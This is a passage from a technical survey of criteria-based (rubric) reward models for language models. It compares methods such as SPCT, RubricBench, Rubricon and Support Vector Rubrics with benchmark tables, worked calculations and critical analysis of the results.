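| Benchmark | Answers per prompt | No explicit criteria | New criteria for each answer | Shared criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2 | 90.0 | 90.3 | 90.6 |
| RewardBench 2 | 4 | 76.7 | 78.8 | 79.8 |
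| RM-Bench | 6 | 79.8 | 81.5 | 83.0 |

The advantage of shared criteria over new ones grows with the number of answers, from 0.3 to 1.5 points. A plausible reason is that scores under different criteria are hard to compare, but the benchmarks also differ in difficulty and subject, which could contribute to the trend.

In CE-RM, the judge scores each criterion, then gives an overall score from 0 to 10 in half-point steps. The judge decides how to weight the criteria and can adjust the overall score for something they missed.

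For each preference pair in training, the model first writes four criteria sets, then evaluates each answer twice under each set, which makes 4 + 16 = 20 outputs. Suppose that under one set the preferred answer gets 8 and 6 and the rejected one gets 5 and 7. The preferred answer wins three of the four comparisons, so the criteria get a reward of 0.75. The evaluation that gave 8 gets 1 because it is higher than both rejected scores, while the one that gave 6 gets 0.5 because it is higher than only one. Evaluations of the rejected answer are rewarded for being lower, so the 5 gets 1 and the 7 gets 0.5. GRPO then compares criteria only with other criteria, and evaluations only with other evaluations of the same answer.

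After reinforcement learning on about 5,700 pairs, CE-RM averaged 77.4% on five benchmarks: the three in the table, JudgeBench, and a set of questions with verifiable answers from PPE. Averaging the scores from four runs raised this to 80.2%, partly by reducing ties. Gemini-2.5-Flash, which also scored answers one at a time, averaged 71.2%. Hu and colleagues compared six combinations of criteria sets and evaluations on the same five benchmarks, and four criteria sets with two evaluations did best, so 77.4% may be slightly optimistic.

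They conclude from that comparison that improving the criteria matters more than improving the evaluations, but another of their experiments suggests the opposite. On the three benchmarks in the table, the model averaged 76.5% after imitation learning and 81.1% after reinforcement learning. When the final model used criteria from the imitation stage, it reached 80.0%. Better criteria therefore account for only 1.1 of the 4.6 points gained, and most of the rest seems to come from better evaluation.

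### Voting and the meta reward model

A single evaluation may leave out an important criterion or contain a mistake. SPCT's model can write new criteria and scores each time it runs, so Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek run it several times and add up each answer's scores. They shuffle the answers before each run to reduce position bias. With 32 runs and scores from 1 to 10, the totals range from 32 to 320, which makes ties less likely.

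Adding scores gives every evaluation a say, including the bad ones. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a meta reward model, a scalar model that predicts whether an evaluation ranks the answers correctly. It scores all the evaluations, and only the top half take part in the vote. Suppose four evaluations give two answers these scores:

| Evaluation | First answer | Second answer | Kept by the meta reward model |
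|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 8 | No |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | No |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | Yes |
| 4 | 7 | 6 | Yes |
| Sum of all four | 26 | 28 | |
| Sum of the last two | 15 | 12 | |

The second answer has the higher plain sum, but filtering the evaluations puts the first answer ahead. The filter helps only if the meta reward model correctly identifies the reliable evaluations.

Adding the scores of 32 samples gave 71.0% on average, compared with 69.9% for one greedy output (generated by always choosing the most likely next word). Filtering the samples first raised the result to 72.8%. Eight samples gave most of the improvement, reaching 70.6% unfiltered and 72.0% filtered. Using only the evaluation that the meta reward model rated highest gave 71.5%, better than adding up all 32 without filtering.

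Liu and colleagues suggest that voting works because more criteria cover more points of view, but their ablation only weakly supports this. Eight votes added 0.7 points over the greedy output when the model wrote criteria and 0.5 when it did not, so most of the benefit may come from averaging out random errors.

The meta reward model may also help by adding a scalar model's opinion of the answers. Like C2's judge, it can simply decide which answer is better and approve the judgments that agree. Filtering improved the score of SPCT's model most on PPE's questions with verifiable answers, from 60.4% to 63.2%. An ordinary scalar model trained on comparable data had scored 66.7% on those questions. If the meta reward model works this way, the written criteria no longer fully explain the final score, because a model that gives no reasons determines which criteria count.

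## Measuring the quality of generated criteria

When a reward model prefers the wrong answer, either the criteria or the judging may be at fault. Preference accuracy alone does not reveal which, so researchers also try to measure the criteria themselves. They use four main tests:

| Test | What researchers do | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Match with human criteria | Count how many human-written criteria the generated set contains | A valid criterion that the human writers left out counts as an error |
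| Preference accuracy | Give different criteria to the same judge and compare its verdicts with the labels | The judge may find the better answer unaided, or the criteria may give it away |
| Agreement with an expert ranking | Rank several answers under generated and expert criteria and compare the rankings | Generated criteria can inflate every score and still give the right order |
| Rating | Ask a model or a person to rate the criteria | A criterion can look sensible and still favour the worse answer |

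Different tests can give conflicting results for the same criteria. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) compares several generators on three sets of financial questions. The generator Qworld covered more of the experts' criteria than the FinAutoRubric generator on all three sets, but its rankings of answers agreed least with the experts' rankings. This measure of coverage ignored the figures in the experts' criteria. When a match had to include the expected figure, FinAutoRubric covered 60.8% of the experts' criteria on one set, and the best competing method covered 32.5%.

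Generated criteria can inflate scores while barely changing rankings. *PanCanBench* (2026) scored 22 models on questions about pancreatic cancer. The average score was 17.9 points higher with AI-generated criteria than with human-curated ones, but 18 of the models moved by one rank or less. This inflation matters little for choosing between models, but in training, scores close to the maximum leave little room to reward a better answer.

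Ratings depend on the rater noticing flaws in the wording. In *Rubrics on Trial*, a model that read two sets of criteria often failed to identify the one with a harmful criterion. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) tries to make ratings more consistent by turning critiques into a list of failure modes, each with instructions for recognising it.

Human-written criteria are not always the best reference. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) had annotators judge answers to research questions and then rank three sets of criteria by coverage and usability. The human-written sets had a win rate of 28%, compared with 40% for sets written by a language model.

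### RubricBench

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, measured how much better judges do with human criteria than with their own. They took 1,147 preference pairs from existing datasets, about 60% of them on general chat and coding and the rest on science and mathematics, instruction following and safety. They kept a pair if it met at least one of these conditions:

- The prompt had several requirements, some of them unstated.
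- The rejected answer looked better, because it was at least 1.5 times as long, had better formatting or sounded more confident.
- Judge models made at least two kinds of reasoning error when they evaluated the pair.

Two annotators then independently wrote criteria for each prompt without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their lists and removed anything subjective or inessential. Each criterion is a yes/no question about one requirement, and most prompts have four to six criteria. Some requirements are only implied, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people.

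Each judge evaluated the pairs without criteria, with criteria it had written from the prompt, and with the human criteria.

| Judge | No criteria (%) | Its own criteria (%) | Human criteria (%) | Gain from human over own criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 | 27.3 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 | 27.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 | 28.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 | 24.9 |
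| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 | 28.3 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 | 22.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 | 26.7 |

Every judge gained more than 20 points from human criteria. DeepSeek-v3.2 gained 19 points from its own criteria, but the other six judges gained only 1.6 to 6.5 points from theirs.

DeepSeek's 38.8% without criteria is worse than guessing because the researchers looked for pairs with answers that would mislead a judge. The low baselines therefore do not show how these judges perform on ordinary pairs. The selection may also exaggerate the advantage of human criteria, because a model's blind spots as a judge probably affect the criteria it writes too, whereas nobody chose pairs to defeat the human criteria.

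Generated criteria did worst on safety, where accuracy ranged from 25% to 39% across the methods tested, compared with 89% to 95% for human criteria. DeepSeek scored 33.8% without criteria and 31.3% with its own, so its criteria did not help. In one example, the user asked for a lurid description of a real singer's headless body. The human criteria required a brief, respectful refusal. The generated criteria required the details the user had requested, and so favoured the answer that supplied them.

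The generator's prompt may partly explain the poor safety results. Zhang and colleagues adapted it from OpenRubrics but did not use the OpenRubrics trained generator. The prompt asks for a checklist of whether the answer "strictly and accurately follows all directives", and a model that follows this literally is unlikely to write a criterion requiring refusal. Other prompting methods also did badly, so this wording cannot be the only cause. The safety results are based on only about 80 pairs.

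### Why more generated criteria did not help

Sampling more criteria did not close the gap. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% with four samples to 46.8% with 32, and Gemini-3-Flash stayed at about 57%. Asking the models to revise their criteria made almost no difference either. Gemini's accuracy went from 58.0% to 58.6% after one revision and 58.2% after a second.

Adding human criteria did help. When Zhang and colleagues gave the judges random subsets of the human lists, Gemini's accuracy rose from 75.4% with up to two criteria to 85.3% with up to eight. Even up to two human criteria gave higher accuracy than any number of generated ones. When the models generated more criteria, they were probably repeating the same kinds instead of finding the missing ones.

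### Counting matches with human criteria

Zhang and colleagues also compared the generated criteria directly with the human ones:

Recall = (human criteria with a match) / (all human criteria)

Hallucination rate = (generated criteria without a match) / (all generated criteria)

Precision = 1 − hallucination rate

F1 = 2 · recall · precision / (recall + precision)

Suppose people wrote five criteria and a model wrote ten. Two of the human criteria match a generated one, so recall is 2/5 = 0.40. Seven of the generated criteria match nothing, so the hallucination rate is 0.70 and precision is 0.30. F1 is 2 · 0.40 · 0.30 / (0.40 + 0.30) ≈ 0.34. The three generated criteria that do match cover only two human ones, so at least two of them check the same thing.

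| Method | Criteria per prompt | Recall (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4 | 54.1 | 38.3 |
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3 | 74.1 | 24.8 |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4 | 76.2 | 28.3 |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8 | 68.7 | 38.2 |
| OpenRubrics prompt | 15.4 | 47.5 | 72.6 | 31.5 |

The low recall is a serious problem because most of these methods missed more than half of what people considered essential. The hallucination rate is harder to interpret. If the human writers omitted "each benefit has medical support" from their criteria for the exercise question, a model that included it would be marked as hallucinating, even though the criterion is good.

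Long lists also automatically raise the share of generated criteria that match no human-written one. If people write five criteria and a model writes 15 that each check something different, at least ten of the model's criteria (67%) will have no match.

Another of the paper's measurements suggests that most unmatched criteria are at least somewhat relevant. Claude 4.5 Haiku rated how necessary each criterion was, from 1 for irrelevant or invented to 5 for essential. It gave a 1 to 17.9% of generated criteria and 10.1% of human ones. The 17.9% is far below the share of generated criteria that were unmatched.

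The matching is also uncertain. A language model counted two criteria as a match only if they would accept and reject essentially the same answers. The model agreed with people on 79% of a sample of 200 criteria. If people found no match for about 70% of those criteria, a matcher that always answered "no match" would do almost as well.

F1 does not reliably predict accuracy. With Gemini-3-Flash as the judge, RocketEval had a higher F1 than the OpenRubrics prompt but slightly lower preference accuracy (56.6% versus 58.1%). F1 and accuracy also moved in opposite directions in Liu and Wang's experiment.

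Recall can be low because the model never wrote the missing criterion or because a later step discarded it. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, distinguished these causes for reviews of company acquisitions, where experts had written 58 to 73 criteria per task. Their system searched the documents in several ways, for example by contract provision and by stated fact, and its full pool of candidates covered 87.6% of the experts' criteria. The 60 highest-ranked candidates covered only 34.9%, although a different choice of 60 could have covered everything the pool did.

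Much of that loss probably comes from the ranking rule, which favours candidates that closely resemble their neighbours in the pool, so near-duplicates rise to the top. Xie and colleagues' coding rate rewards variety instead. The experiment covers only four test tasks, and the same model wrote the criteria and judged the matches. Still, the distinction is useful, because a better generator will not help if the selection step discards the criteria it produces.

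### How verdicts go wrong

Two of RubricBench's examples show how plausible criteria can reverse a verdict. In the first, a user asked for Java code to convert any SQL database query into a query for MongoDB, a different kind of database, "to handle all the cases", which is unrealistic. The human criteria required the answer to say so, define which queries it supports and write code for those. The generated criteria required complete coverage, using a particular software library and design pattern. They favoured an answer that falsely claimed to handle everything over one that was honest about its limits.

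In the second case, the user wrote "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" without giving an interest rate. The human criteria required the answer to identify the missing rate, ask for it and avoid calculating from a guess. The generated criteria checked the arithmetic under whatever rate the answer assumed. They rejected the answer that asked for the rate and accepted one that assumed 3%. The human criteria are disputable here too, because an answer that used 3% as an example and also asked for the real rate might help the user most but would fail one of them.

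Judges also make mistakes with human criteria. In one programming task, the user needed a complete replacement for a function that places planets. The judge noted that the second answer did not include the complete function but chose it for its better explanation, treating a mandatory requirement as one that other strengths could offset.

Another task required a screenplay about a real NFL quarterback. The judge decided that both answers failed the quarterback requirement, then chose the one that met more criteria overall. Zhang and colleagues classify this as a judging error, but weighting all criteria equally would lead to the same choice.

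In a third case, both answers to a question about hydration met every human criterion, and the judge broke the tie with a standard of its own. Zhang and colleagues blame the judge again, although the criteria did not distinguish between the answers.

### Refining criteria against example answers: Rubricon

Asking a model to revise its criteria did not help on RubricBench. *Rubricon*, published in October 2026, instead refines them by checking how they score example answers. For each prompt, it needs answers from a stronger model and a weaker one. The experiments used five from GPT-5.1 and three from Llama-3.1-8B. Each criterion c then gets a number called the strong–weak edge:

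e(c) = (share of the stronger model's answers that pass c) − (share of the weaker model's answers that pass c)

If 80% of the stronger model's answers pass and 30% of the weaker model's do, the edge is +0.50. A negative edge suggests that the criterion favours worse answers. The method has three stages:

1. A language model writes five criteria sets, and Rubricon keeps the one with the highest average edge.
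2. Rubricon adds missing criteria. It takes useful ones from the other four sets and checks the prompt for requirements that the set does not cover. A model also writes some deliberately weak answers and one meant to satisfy every criterion. A reviewer that sees only the prompt and an answer looks for defects or omissions, which become new criteria.
3. Rubricon removes criteria with an edge below −0.10 and those that a weak or evasive answer could satisfy.

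The second and third stages then run again.

The edge is useful only if the stronger model's answers are better. In the experiments, GPT-5.1 wrote both the criteria and the strong answers, so a criterion could have a high edge because it described GPT-5.1's habits rather than the quality of an answer. The main test partly guards against this by using new answers from eight other models, including versions of Claude and Gemini. The researchers ranked those answers under the generated criteria and again under the expert criteria, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. They also measured preference accuracy on RubricBench.

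| Method | Professional tasks | Consumer tasks | Finance and law | Health | RubricBench accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRubrics | 0.202 | 0.276 | 0.071 | 0.119 | 57.5 |
| Coding agent, free to choose its method | 0.283 | 0.333 | 0.363 | 0.294 | 59.3 |
| RRD, which splits broad criteria into narrower ones | 0.394 | 0.316 | 0.497 | 0.365 | 58.7 |
| Rubricon | 0.424 | 0.385 | 0.516 | 0.388 | 59.8 |

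Rubricon's average correlation was 0.428, compared with 0.393 for RRD. The comparison with OpenRubrics is less fair because its generator received only the prompt, while the other methods also received example answers and, for two of the benchmarks, material written by experts.

The RubricBench column includes only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.10, which left 51% of the comparisons for Rubricon and 62% for OpenRubrics. If a coin toss decided the remaining comparisons, Rubricon would score 55.0% and OpenRubrics 54.7%. Rubricon's criteria agree better with experts' rankings but have no clear advantage on these preference pairs.

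More than half of the improvement in correlation is possible without refinement. The selected first draft had an average correlation of 0.364. Combining all five drafts, duplicates included, raised it to 0.402, but the combined set averaged 103 criteria, compared with 32 in Rubricon's. More criteria improved agreement with experts, while on RubricBench extra samples did not improve accuracy. A developer who used only one of these tests could draw the wrong conclusion about whether to generate more.

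One example shows why the removal stage matters. A user wrote that a friend had eaten peanuts and now had a swollen throat and difficulty breathing. One criterion added in the second stage penalised certainty about the diagnosis, so it counted against an answer that plainly called this anaphylaxis. That answer had scored higher than a more cautious one under the physicians' criteria. The correlation with the physicians' ranking fell from 0.613 to 0.420 after the additions, then rose to 0.925 when Rubricon removed this criterion and six others. With only eight answers to rank, a few changes of position can shift the correlation a lot.

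### Testing judges one criterion at a time

Researchers measure judging separately from the criteria by asking a judge whether one answer meets one criterion and comparing its decision with a reference label. They often report balanced accuracy, which averages the judge's accuracy on criteria that the answer meets and on those it fails, so a judge that marks every criterion as met scores 50%.

For *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 2,458 such decisions, all with human labels. The decisions cover research reports of about 7,000 tokens and coding agent records averaging 49,000 tokens.

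| Judge | Research reports (%) | Coding records (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 94.5 | 90.5 |
| Gemini-3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |

The best judges are about as accurate as people, but the accuracy of small ones can be close to chance. Generated criteria may be harder to judge than the ones used to test the judges, because the researchers removed vague criteria and ones that combined several conditions.

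Judges erred mainly by accepting answers that met only part of a criterion or by adding requirements that the criterion did not contain. The mistakes of three of the strongest models overlapped by only 16% to 21% on average, so a second model can catch many of the first one's errors. Running the same judge repeatedly helps less, and most of the benefit came within three to five votes. The judge in the Rubricon experiments, GPT-5 mini, agreed with its own earlier decisions on 97.2% of criteria. Its agreement with experts was much lower, with a kappa of 0.58, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

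In *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested judges on more disputed decisions about instruction following. They kept cases in which four models disagreed when checking a whole list of criteria at once. If the models agreed after checking each criterion separately, the case counted as easy. If they still disagreed, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 reviewed the four models' reasons, and the case entered the hard set if both reached the same decision.

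GPT-4o's balanced accuracy fell from 84.4% on the easy set to 56.0% on the hard one. o3 scored highest on the hard set, at 84.8%, but it had helped to create the labels. In a sample of 160 cases across both sets, people agreed with 85% of the labels, so some of the judges' apparent errors may be errors in the labels.

Checking one criterion per call was much more accurate than checking the whole list. When the judges reasoned first, GPT-4.1 scored 82.2% checking criteria one at a time and 70.4% checking the whole list. The usual difference is probably smaller, because the researchers chose cases on which models had disagreed while checking whole lists. Peng and colleagues found that the number of criteria per call made little difference for research reports, but on coding records every model they tested did worse with four or five criteria per call, often by more than ten points.

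A judge may also err more often in one direction than the other. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared several judges with a panel of three stronger models. On science questions, GPT-4o-mini wrongly passed 19.8% of criteria and wrongly failed 4.4%. For the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 5.5% and 2.4%.

The wrong passes the researchers collected during training fell into three groups of similar size: the judge passed a compound criterion that was only partly met, treated something unstated as stated, or accepted content that was merely related. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such studies, concludes that judges err mostly by passing criteria that were not met. Exceptions include GPT-5.4, which Peng and colleagues found too strict on coding records.

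### Separating bad criteria from bad judging

Zhang and colleagues compared both sources of error on 100 random pairs from RubricBench. People and Gemini each judged the pairs with human criteria and with criteria that Gemini had generated:

| Who judged | Human criteria (%) | Generated criteria (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92 | 61 |
| Gemini | 83 | 54 |

Replacing the generated criteria with human ones raised accuracy by 31 points when people judged and 29 when Gemini did. Replacing Gemini with people raised it by only 9 points with human criteria and 7 with generated ones. On these pairs, the generated criteria caused far more errors than Gemini's judging did. The estimate for judging is rough, because a difference of 7 to 9 points on 100 pairs could be largely due to chance.

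A developer can use the same idea to diagnose individual errors:

1. Ask people who have not seen the criteria which answer is better. If they disagree with the label or with each other, set the pair aside, because the label may be wrong.
2. Have an expert mark each answer against the generated criteria exactly as written, then combine the marks by the system's usual rule.
3. If this also gives the wrong verdict, the judge is not the main problem. Compare the criteria with ones that a person writes from the prompt alone. In the SQL example, this would reveal that no generated criterion asks for honesty about limits. If a needed criterion is missing, check whether the generator wrote it and a later step discarded it. If the criteria are sound, the fault lies in the combining rule.
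4. If the expert's marks give the right verdict, compare them with the judge's. Different marks mean that the judge misread an answer or a criterion. If the marks are the same, the judge ignored them in its verdict, as it did in the planet example.
5. Give the judge the human criteria, and give the generated criteria to a stronger judge. Repeating this over many pairs shows which replacement would improve accuracy more.

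The second step requires expertise. When the Rubricon researchers re-marked 367 expert-labelled decisions on professional tasks, they agreed with the experts on 64.0%, while GPT-5 mini agreed on 72.5%. If experts are too expensive, a panel of strong models from different companies can replace them, as in Mahmoud and colleagues' study. Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for gaps in the criteria by asking strong judges to compare answers without any criteria. If these judges prefer a different answer from judges who use the criteria, the criteria may be missing something important.

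A sample of correct verdicts needs the same checks, since some will be right by luck.

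## Comparison with reward models trained directly on pairwise labels

Most methods that write criteria still depend on preference pairs, and only a few, such as *Rubrics on Trial*, construct their own. OpenRubrics, SyncPL, Rubric-ARM and Kawabata and Sugawara's C2 all use preference labels to choose which criteria or judgments to train on, whereas a scalar model uses them to fit a score. Researchers nevertheless claim that methods that use criteria need fewer labels, transfer better to new kinds of prompt, resist surface cues, and give verdicts that a person can check and correct.

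### A shared base model and shared labels

Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek came closest to a controlled comparison by training a scalar model and the criteria-writing SPCT model from the same base, Gemma-2-27B, on largely the same preference data.

| Model | RewardBench | PPE, human preferences | PPE, verifiable answers | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
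| SPCT without written criteria | 82.0 | 62.8 | 58.2 | 67.1 | 67.5 |
| SPCT | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |

SPCT's lead of 1.3 points depends entirely on RMB, the test of everyday helpfulness and harmlessness. Without RMB, the scalar model averages 72.2% and SPCT 70.2%. On questions with verifiable answers, the scalar model leads by 6.9 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that the scalar model picks up hidden features of reasoning problems, whereas a generative model has to reason well enough to check the solution. Giving SPCT's model a reference answer or letting it reason at greater length reduced this weakness.

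SPCT's 1.3-point lead is small given that the training data favoured it. Both models learned from the preference pairs in SPCT's reinforcement learning stage, but SPCT had first trained on about 186,000 evaluations from a much larger model and 1.07 million general instruction examples. The researchers had also removed the examples that a smaller generative model always judged correctly, so the scalar model learned from data filtered for a different kind of model.

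### Support Vector Rubrics

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, argue that models write poor criteria because they describe good answers in general. Two close answers often share those qualities, so the judge needs criteria that separate them. Their method, SVR, appeared in June 2026. It learns a fixed bank of criteria from preference pairs and picks a few for each prompt:

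1. For each pair, GPT-OSS-120B reads both answers and the label and writes two to six criteria that the preferred answer meets better. After merging and pruning, the final bank holds 1,024 criteria.
2. A judge compares the answers on each criterion. The result, z, is 1 if only the first answer passes, −1 if only the second does, and 0 otherwise, plus or minus 0.25 for whichever answer the judge considers better.
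3. A small neural network reads the words of the prompt and gives each criterion a relevance α, which is zero for most of them. Each criterion also has a weight w that is the same for every prompt.
4. Training adjusts the relevances and weights so that the preferred answer wins.
5. After each round, the method collects the pairs that it misjudged or barely got right. A model writes a plausible but worse answer for each, and these hard cases produce new criteria. Criteria with little weight or use drop out.

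The margin between answers a and b is

F = Σ αᵢ(x) · wᵢ · zᵢ(x, a, b)

In the exercise example, let a be the plain answer, and suppose three criteria have relevances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and weights of 2, 1 and 1. Only the plain answer is clear to a lay reader, so z is 1.25 for the first criterion. Both answers have medical support, but the judge slightly prefers the technical one, so z is −0.25 for the second. Only the technical answer explains how the benefits arise, so z is −1.25 for the third. The margin is 1.25 − 0.075 − 0.25 = 0.925, which is positive, so the plain answer wins.

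The main part of SVR's training loss is log(1 + e^(−F)), or −log sigmoid(F). This is the Bradley-Terry loss with F in place of the difference between two scores. SVR is therefore also a reward model trained on pairwise labels, but it uses readable judgments instead of a scalar model's hidden features.

Sun and colleagues trained their model on 36,591 pairs from HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences. They compared it with Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters, on RubricBench and on twelve categories from RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench.

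| Method | RubricBench (%) | Average of the twelve categories (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B with human criteria | 83.1 | – |
| SVR, with GPT-OSS-120B as judge | 82.8 | 87.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (scalar) | 61.0 | 90.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B with self-written criteria | 59.0 | 78.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B without criteria | 55.2 | 87.0 |
| Rubric-ARM | 48.6 | 68.1 |

On RubricBench, SVR is nearly as accurate as criteria that people wrote for each prompt, but apparently not because it finds the same requirements. The two disagree on 26.8% of pairs, and each is right where the other is wrong on about 13% of all pairs. SVR also reaches 81.5% accuracy with a single criterion per prompt, while six equally weighted criteria give 64.3%.

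Sun and colleagues explain the result with one criterion by saying that a hard comparison often depends on a single point. Their usage counts don't fit this explanation well. Across RubricBench, coding criteria were active 32 times and science and mathematics criteria twice, although the benchmark has many such questions. Safety criteria were active 14,603 times. The counts add up to 45,693, but six criteria for each of 1,147 pairs would give 6,882, so the paper's description of the counts cannot be right. If the counts themselves are accurate, they suggest that SVR applies much the same general criteria to most prompts.

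The model may therefore have learned broad preferences that HelpSteer3 and RubricBench share. The researchers removed 1,868 training examples whose text overlapped with the test benchmarks, which suggests that the datasets share some sources. A scalar model trained on the same 36,591 pairs would show how much of the gain comes from the data, but the paper doesn't include one.

On the general benchmarks, the criteria barely changed the judge's average. They raised accuracy on precise instructions from 67.5% to 81.9%, compared with Skywork's 64.1%, but lowered the average on the other eleven categories from 88.8% to 87.7%. Safety scores fell most, from 91.4% to 82.8% on RewardBench and from 83.3% to 72.4% on RewardBench 2. The bank has only 33 safety criteria because HelpSteer3 contains few examples of refusals.

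### Why Rubric-ARM did badly, and an alternative to criteria

According to Sun and colleagues, Rubric-ARM scored 68.1% because its criteria override the judge's general sense of quality without providing a more precise standard. Their results can't establish this, because Rubric-ARM's models have 8 billion parameters while the judge that outscored it has 120 billion, and there is no score for Rubric-ARM's judge without criteria.

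Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran that test in *Beyond Rubrics*. They also propose replacing separate criteria for each prompt with a "skill", a reusable set of instructions for a whole domain such as factuality or mathematics.

| Judge | Guidance | RewardBench 2 (%) | RewardBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 57.0 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Its own criteria | 50.6 | 78.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Skill | 70.5 | 87.0 |
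| Rubric-ARM's judge | None | 62.0 | 85.5 |
| Rubric-ARM's judge | Rubric-ARM's criteria | 60.8 | 79.4 |
| Rubric-ARM's judge | Skill | 75.4 | 88.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | None | 68.3 | 89.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Its own criteria | 68.7 | 88.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Skill | 86.8 | 93.8 |

Rubric-ARM's criteria made its own judge worse overall. They raised accuracy on precise instructions from 45.0% to 57.3% but lowered it on RewardBench's safety questions from 84.5% to 62.8%. These results may overstate the harm, because Yue and colleagues used one common prompt for all the judges instead of Rubric-ARM's own. Safety was also one of Rubric-ARM's weakest areas in Sun's tests, whereas its original evaluation focused heavily on instruction following, where criteria help most. Its low average in Sun's table is probably due both to the model's small size and to criteria that lower its accuracy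 on safety questions.

A skill consists of a workflow, which explains how to compare answers and what to check first, and principles that apply under stated conditions. A list of criteria rarely includes instructions such as "if the question has a false premise, prefer the answer that corrects it".

To create a skill, the judge first evaluates 100 labelled cases from the domain. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then studies the results in small batches, with the correct choices in view, and proposes five workflows. The method keeps the two that work best on the 100 cases, along with a merged version, and adds principles to each. It then picks the skill that scores highest on the same cases. Trying several workflows mattered more than repeatedly revising a single skill, which gave no steady improvement.

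The comparison with criteria is uneven because the 100 cases come from the same benchmark category as the test questions. A skill can therefore include the benchmark's conventions, such as which refusals count as good, while a criteria generator is given only the prompt. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on RewardBench 2's safety questions rose from 69.6% to 93.3% with a skill. This gain is useful to a developer who has examples of the intended task, but it is weak evidence that skills are better than criteria in general.

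### Fewer labels

Xie and colleagues report that a Qwen3-8B judge using criteria from 70 preference pairs scored 80.9% on RewardBench 2, compared with 78.2% for a Skywork scalar model built on Qwen3-8B and trained on 26 million pairs. They describe this as a 370,000-fold reduction in data.

However, most of the judge's ability comes from the underlying model rather than the 70 pairs. Averaged over RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, Qwen3-8B scored 81.8% without criteria or preference pairs, almost the same as the scalar model's 82.0%. The criteria raised its score to 84.6%. Another Skywork model of the same size, built on Llama, averaged 90.9%, higher than Claude Sonnet 4 with the learned criteria (88.9%).

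The experiment is better evidence that criteria are an effective way to use a few labels. Showing Qwen3-8B five labelled pairs as examples lowered its average to 79.3%, so extracting criteria from the pairs worked better than showing the model the pairs themselves. More labels may add little after that, since Xie's selection stopped early and CDRRM gained little from more training data.

Neither experiment trains a scalar model on equally small samples, so it remains unclear how many labels a scalar model needs to outperform a judge with criteria. The number also depends on the judge. A strong judge is useful without any labels, whereas the part of a scalar model that produces the score has to be trained from scratch.

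### Transfer to new prompts and new judges

Criteria can be reused with different judge models. Sun and colleagues learned their bank of criteria with GPT-OSS-120B, then used it unchanged with four other judges. Accuracy on RubricBench ranged from 77.4% to 82.4%, compared with 55.3% to 63.7% without criteria. A developer who switches to a better base model can keep the bank but would have to retrain a scalar reward model.

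The evidence on new kinds of prompt is less consistent. Xie's criteria came from general chat, yet they raised a Qwen3-32B judge's accuracy on RM-Bench by 6.6 points on chat, 2.6 on mathematics and 2.1 on code. SPCT's large lead on RMB also supports using criteria, although its training data was more varied than the scalar model's.

Yue and colleagues found that a skill learned on one set of questions could raise or lower accuracy on another. A skill from RewardBench's reasoning questions raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on RM-Bench's mathematics questions by a relative 32%, more than a skill learned on the mathematics questions themselves. But a skill from RewardBench 2's "focus" category, which tests whether answers stay on topic, lowered accuracy on factuality from about 52% to 41%, a relative drop of 21%. A single skill for all of JudgeBench's subjects helped stronger models but not Qwen3-4B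 or Qwen3-8B, apparently because the small models could not follow its branching instructions.

Training a generator to write criteria for each prompt might avoid such mismatches, but Rubric-ARM's trained generator did poorly on safety, as did SVR's fixed bank. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a generator trained on preferences between research reports and calls for tests on other subjects and report formats.

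### Resistance to surface cues

Wang and colleagues argue that a scalar model tends to learn surface features because it cannot reason about the qualities behind a label. The scalar model Skywork scored only 61.0% on RubricBench, where many of the worse answers look attractive, which seems to support this claim. But GPT-OSS-120B scored even lower without criteria, so the weakness is not specific to scalar models.

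RM-Bench's hard comparisons also set style against quality, but there Skywork scored highest with 84.9%, followed by SVR with 83.9%. GPT-OSS-120B scored 81.8% without criteria and 68.1% with criteria it wrote itself. Rubric-ARM scored 50.2%, which is about chance. A scalar model trained on good data can therefore resist the influence of style at least as well as a judge with learned criteria.

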